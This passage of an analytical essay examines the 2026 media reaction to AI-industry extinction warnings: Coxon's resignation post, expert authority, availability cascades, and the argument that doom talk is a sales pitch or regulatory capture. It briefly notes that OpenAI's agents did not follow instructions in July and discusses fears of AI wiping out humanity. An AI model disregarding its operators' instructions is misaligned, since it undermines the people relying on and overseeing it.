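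The wording also differed, although Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. In the sentence he quotes, Leike complains about the priority OpenAI gave to "safety culture and processes." Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, but did not use Coxon's blunt phrase "kill us all," which needs no explanation.

The incidents and the public's mood are good explanations of why politicians were ready to respond in September, but luck may explain why they responded to this post in particular. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it and so repeat it to others. A cascade can begin because one widely followed account happens to share a post at the right moment. It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 150 million views are not evidence that he was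 right.

### Whose expertise counted

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Prospect, she thinks reporters believe people from the industry whether they promise wonders or predict disaster, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". She wants the discussion to include many other kinds of expertise, to counter the power technology companies are accumulating. The magazine adds that there had been remarkably little questioning of where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because people assume those who make a technology must know best.

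In 2019 Galanos had made nearly the opposite complaint, that celebrities were talking about AI while specialists were absent. Specialists were now taking part, but Bender objects that they are the wrong ones, or at least too few kinds of specialist. Muehlhauser's point from 2014 supports her, since skill at building AI systems does not make anyone good at forecasting what those systems will do in ten years.

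Coxon claimed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, and that they may be right. Having just worked there, he was well placed to report what his colleagues believed. His three years of work on pretraining help him judge the second claim, but they don't settle it, and a linguist, a security specialist or an economist might know relevant things that he doesn't. Much of the coverage treated his authority on the first claim as if it extended to the second. The Daily Wire made the reverse mistake when it complained that he was too junior, because even a junior employee can hear what colleagues say.

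### Does danger sell?

Coxon wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." He had reason to expect the accusation, because The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* had made it earlier in the year, after an Anthropic co-founder predicted that AI would probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Ibarra and Kitsuse used the term "counter-rhetoric of insincerity" for replies that allege a hidden motive behind a claim.

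Critics of the warnings often use the word "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech. Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition, criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", and applies the word to people inside the industry who warn about their own products. The definition fits a critic or journalist who repeats Hubinger's number better than Hubinger, who on this view would be supplying the hype.

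Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A warning of extinction makes a product look powerful.
2. Looking powerful brings a company investment or favourable rules.
3. People in the industry issue the warnings for that reason.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that danger suggests power, so customers will assume that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can handle their email. This is plausible, but he does not test it on customers. A warning can also make a product look defective, because a business that wants software to pay its staff needs it to follow instructions, and OpenAI's agents did not do that in July.

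Seymour adds that the fear itself is confused. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that the warnings are based on mistaking a regularity in its behaviour for an inner purpose that could produce further purposes. The sales-pitch argument does not depend on this claim about whether AI is dangerous, because a product can be dangerous and look powerful for that reason.

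On investment, Serazio points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public, perhaps at valuations of a trillion dollars. Replying to this kind of argument in his newsletter, Big Technology, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz wrote that the companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations, and that the warnings were leading politicians to call for hearings and pauses. If the warnings were marketing, he wrote, they were "a massive failure", and he thought they could hurt both companies' plans to go public.

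The warnings did not prevent Anthropic's flotation. On 20 November, Kennedy (2026) referred to the company's new investors in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, and Channel 4 News put its value at more than $2 trillion. It is unclear whether the warnings hurt the sale, as Kantrowitz thought they could, or helped it, because investors could also consider the company's revenue, and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Coxon had left quietly.

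The charge about favourable rules is older. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that suit a company and burden its competitors. Amodei mentions this accusation in his September essay. It fits his proposals better than Coxon's, because large companies can afford permanent outside evaluators more easily than small ones, and a shared limit on the pace of progress benefits whoever is already ahead. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier.

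A temporary ban on improving models, which Coxon thought might be necessary, would stop Anthropic's main work, and so would Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei's later position is also odd for a company seeking regulatory capture. According to thezvi, he opposes broad federal preemption of state laws, although a large company would usually prefer one set of rules to fifty. Trump refused the slowdown, so if the strategy was to spread fear, it had not yet worked on the person whose agreement mattered most.

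### Motives and effects

Of the three critics, the Canadian writer Paris Marx makes the strongest claim about motive. The full title of *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) ends with "So It Can Fill Its Pockets", and the subtitle adds that such stories impress potential investors. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, though he describes Hubinger's reply as officially sanctioned. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be. If intent doesn't matter, the argument is about the warnings' effects and no longer explains why people give them.

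The best evidence against a purely commercial motive is that the worry is so old. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, told Canadian members of parliament that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades old and he had been in the field longer than OpenAI or Anthropic had existed. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. People on the SL4 mailing list in 2002 had nothing to sell, but their sincerity does not prove that a company in 2026 is sincere, because a business can use a belief that its founders honestly held. Seymour himself notes that fear of extinction was part of the justification for founding OpenAI.

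The argument also tends to assume that everyone in the industry wants the same things, although an employee and a company can have opposite interests. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but his post could raise their value by making AI look powerful or lower it by helping to bring about a ban, so he probably had no clear financial reason to speak.

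Kantrowitz points out that speaking out can benefit a whistleblower in other ways, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that lobby against AI. That gives the whistleblower a motive unrelated to selling Claude, and speaking out harms the company. Hubinger's position was different because he kept his job and said publicly that his employer was not clearly on track to solve the problem he was in charge of.

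Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) make a version of the criticism that doesn't depend on motive in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, published months before Coxon resigned. They describe "decoys", subjects of debate that draw attention away from how money, data centres and influence are accumulating in a few hands. Safety and regulation are among their five examples. They write that some decoys are deliberate and well-meaning critics create others, but that the industry benefits either way. This avoids guessing at people's intentions, but it makes the theory hard to test. If supporters, critics and regulators can all strengthen the industry by discussing AI, it is unclear what a warning that weakened the industry would look like. One answer would be a ban that cut off investment, and several politicians were proposing one that September.

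Fear can lead a researcher to post an estimate she sincerely believes, and her shares may then rise because investors decide the product must be extraordinary. Her gain is a reason to check the claim against evidence from people who gain nothing by it, but it doesn't show whether she is right. Amodei had warned the buyers of Anthropic's shares about bioweapons and about superintelligent AI that might wipe out humanity, and Kennedy observes that they will have only themselves to blame if it all goes wrong.
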